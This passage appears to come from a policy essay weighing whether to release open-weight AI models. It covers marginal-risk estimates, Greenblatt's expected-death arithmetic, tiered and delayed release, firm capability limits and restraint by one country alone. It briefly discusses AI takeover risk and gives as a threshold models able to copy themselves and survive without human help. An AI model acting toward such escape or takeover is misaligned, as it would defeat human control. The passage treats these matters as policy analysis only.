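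Critics can also object that the method favours release when evidence is weak, because researchers must demonstrate marginal risk before anyone restricts a release. OpenAI was able to compare gpt-oss directly with rival models and found that it added only limited risk. But that study took deliberate work by a company with large resources, and it could not test a real attack. For a new kind of weapon, convincing evidence might not exist until someone has used it.

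### Accepting misuse to reduce another danger

A more unusual defence of openness concedes that the harm could be very large. In 2025, Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make weapons. Ryan Greenblatt then estimated, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), that open models with that ability would lead to about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if such models existed only on servers with strong safeguards.

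Most of the estimate comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt assumes killed about 30 million people. Raising the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. Greenblatt calls the figure very uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent people want to carry out such an attack, and a widely reported first attack could inspire others.

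At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that ordinary benefits could match this, since open release would have to make the world economy 0.1 to 1 per cent larger than it would be if the same models were hosted instead. As a rough guide, if open weights added a hundredth of the 2.2 per cent figure for open-source software, they would be worth about $22 billion a year in a $100 trillion economy. That is far less than the cost of 100,000 deaths, but at least ten times the cost of the 200 deaths in the invented example. The economic case for release therefore depends mostly on which estimate of the harm is right.

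Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits probably outweigh the harms, because open weights could reduce the risk that humanity loses control of much more powerful AI. They would help researchers outside the companies work on safety and make more people aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average, or 1.6 billion people out of 8 billion. Reducing this total by one part in 16,000 would prevent as many deaths as a year of open release would cause.

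That calculation requires only a small reduction in danger largely because it uses the 20 per cent estimate. Someone who expected AI to kill 0.1 per cent of humanity would need open weights to reduce the danger by more than 1 per cent to offset the same year of deaths. Open weights also may not reduce the danger at all. Greenblatt acknowledges that they could help people make AI more powerful as well as safer, and doesn't try to justify the net effect in full.

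Another objection is that the people who would die in an epidemic have not agreed to take that risk for the sake of safety research. Greenblatt accepts much of this, calling the deaths "a large tax in blood" and describing a release that carries this risk as a unilateral and aggressive act unless a legitimate, impartial body made the decision, such as an informed and representative citizens' assembly.

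For these reasons, Greenblatt does not campaign for or against such releases. Companies should keep the promises they have made, test their models properly, filter virology out of the training data and support better screening of DNA orders. Greenblatt guesses that filtering could cut the risk to a half or a third, and that screening could remove most of it at this level of capability. Structured access would weaken the case for open release, because much of the benefit of openness comes from research that companies could allow on their own servers.

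### Tiered and delayed release

Özcan and colleagues propose a graded approach to release instead of a choice between open and closed. Developers would open a model only after credible evidence shows that they can control its risks, and would give more limited access to models that fail this test. The strongest reason for this approach is that open-weight models differ enormously. Among the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times as large as others, so a rule strict enough for the largest would needlessly restrict the smallest.

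Under a tiered system, a company might publish a small model immediately, let the public use a stronger one on the company's servers, and allow only vetted researchers to retrain the strongest. Meta's releases in 2026 roughly followed this pattern, though Meta chose the tiers itself. Özcan and colleagues want common standards because one company is now free to publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

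The system would be only as reliable as the tests that assign models to tiers, and current tests can't show conclusively how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. Tiers also keep the most dangerous models from independent researchers, who may have the most to learn from them. If developers choose which researchers to admit, they can exclude their critics.

Delaying release is a simpler version of the same idea. Suppose a model would add $200 million a year to losses from cyberattacks, and defenders who had it could halve that rate after six months of repairs. If the developer published the weights at once, the added losses would be $100 million in the first six months and $50 million in the next six. If it gave the model only to defenders for the first six months, there would be no added losses in that period and $50 million in the next six months. The delay would save $100 million,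 but everyone else would wait half a year for the benefits.

Delaying the release of weights helps only if defenders get early access and use it to make repairs. Otherwise, it just postpones the harm. Delay also suits cybersecurity better than biology, where stronger public health systems and new vaccines may take years. Moonshot waited less than two weeks before publishing its weights, which gave defenders very little time to act.

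### The case for a firm limit

Supporters of a firm limit want developers to keep a model's weights private if its capabilities exceed a certain level, whatever the expected benefits of release. The best argument for this is that tests can be wrong and an open release can't be reversed.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests have missed an ability that would cause 1,000 deaths a year. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the problem after three months, a missed ability would kill 250 people, so the expected toll is 12.5 deaths. If the developer releases the weights and the danger lasts ten years, it would kill 10,000 people, and the expected toll is 500. The same testing error leads to 40 times as many deaths when the weights are public. A developer that weighs only its best estimate of the risk will miss this difference.

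A firm limit is also easier for outsiders to check. A company that weighs benefits against risks in private can almost always find a benefit large enough to justify what it already wants to do. The limit would also stop a series of small additions before their total became very large.

The usual reply is that nobody knows where to set the limit. If it applied as soon as a developer couldn't rule out that a model would help novices, it might already cover many open-weight models, and the public would lose sure benefits to prevent a harm that may never occur. Greenblatt would set the limit higher, at models that could speed up progress in AI algorithms by roughly half, survive and copy themselves without human help, or significantly accelerate research on biological weapons.

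Some supporters of a firm limit want one early to set a precedent. Greenblatt is not convinced, because an early limit would mean a bitter political fight over releases that might do more good than harm. Greenblatt also expected large companies and governments to lose interest in open release once models became dangerous enough. Meta's decision on Muse Wonder fits that expectation, but Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro despite its cyber abilities fits it less well.

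### Restraint in one country

Even a well-chosen limit might achieve little if only one country applied it. When Meta launched Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs" (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). The formula supports part of this complaint. If an American company withholds a model that is no better than one people can already download from a Chinese developer, an attacker's chance of success does not change, but American users have to rely on a foreign model or pay for a hosted one.

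The argument is much weaker for a model that is ahead of every open one. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the same gap held for the invented biological example, withholding the new model until open models caught up would prevent roughly 70 to 120 expected deaths, fewer than the formula gives for a full year. Defenders could also use the time to prepare.

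Open release can also help the foreign competitors its American supporters worry about. A foreign developer can download and build on Muse Spark Open as easily as an American one. A government that wants to keep its country's lead in AI therefore has a reason to oppose open release of the country's strongest models, even if it supports open release of weaker ones.

Google states in its framework that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole frontier AI field adopts them, and "of limited social utility if not". This is a good reason to seek an agreement, but each developer can also use it as an excuse to wait for the others. Moonshot, a Chinese company, has also shown restraint by cutting material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

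Governments have not agreed on limits on releasing open-weight models. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, sixty-four signatories endorsed a declaration in favour of open-source AI. The declaration did not treat the most capable models separately, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it.
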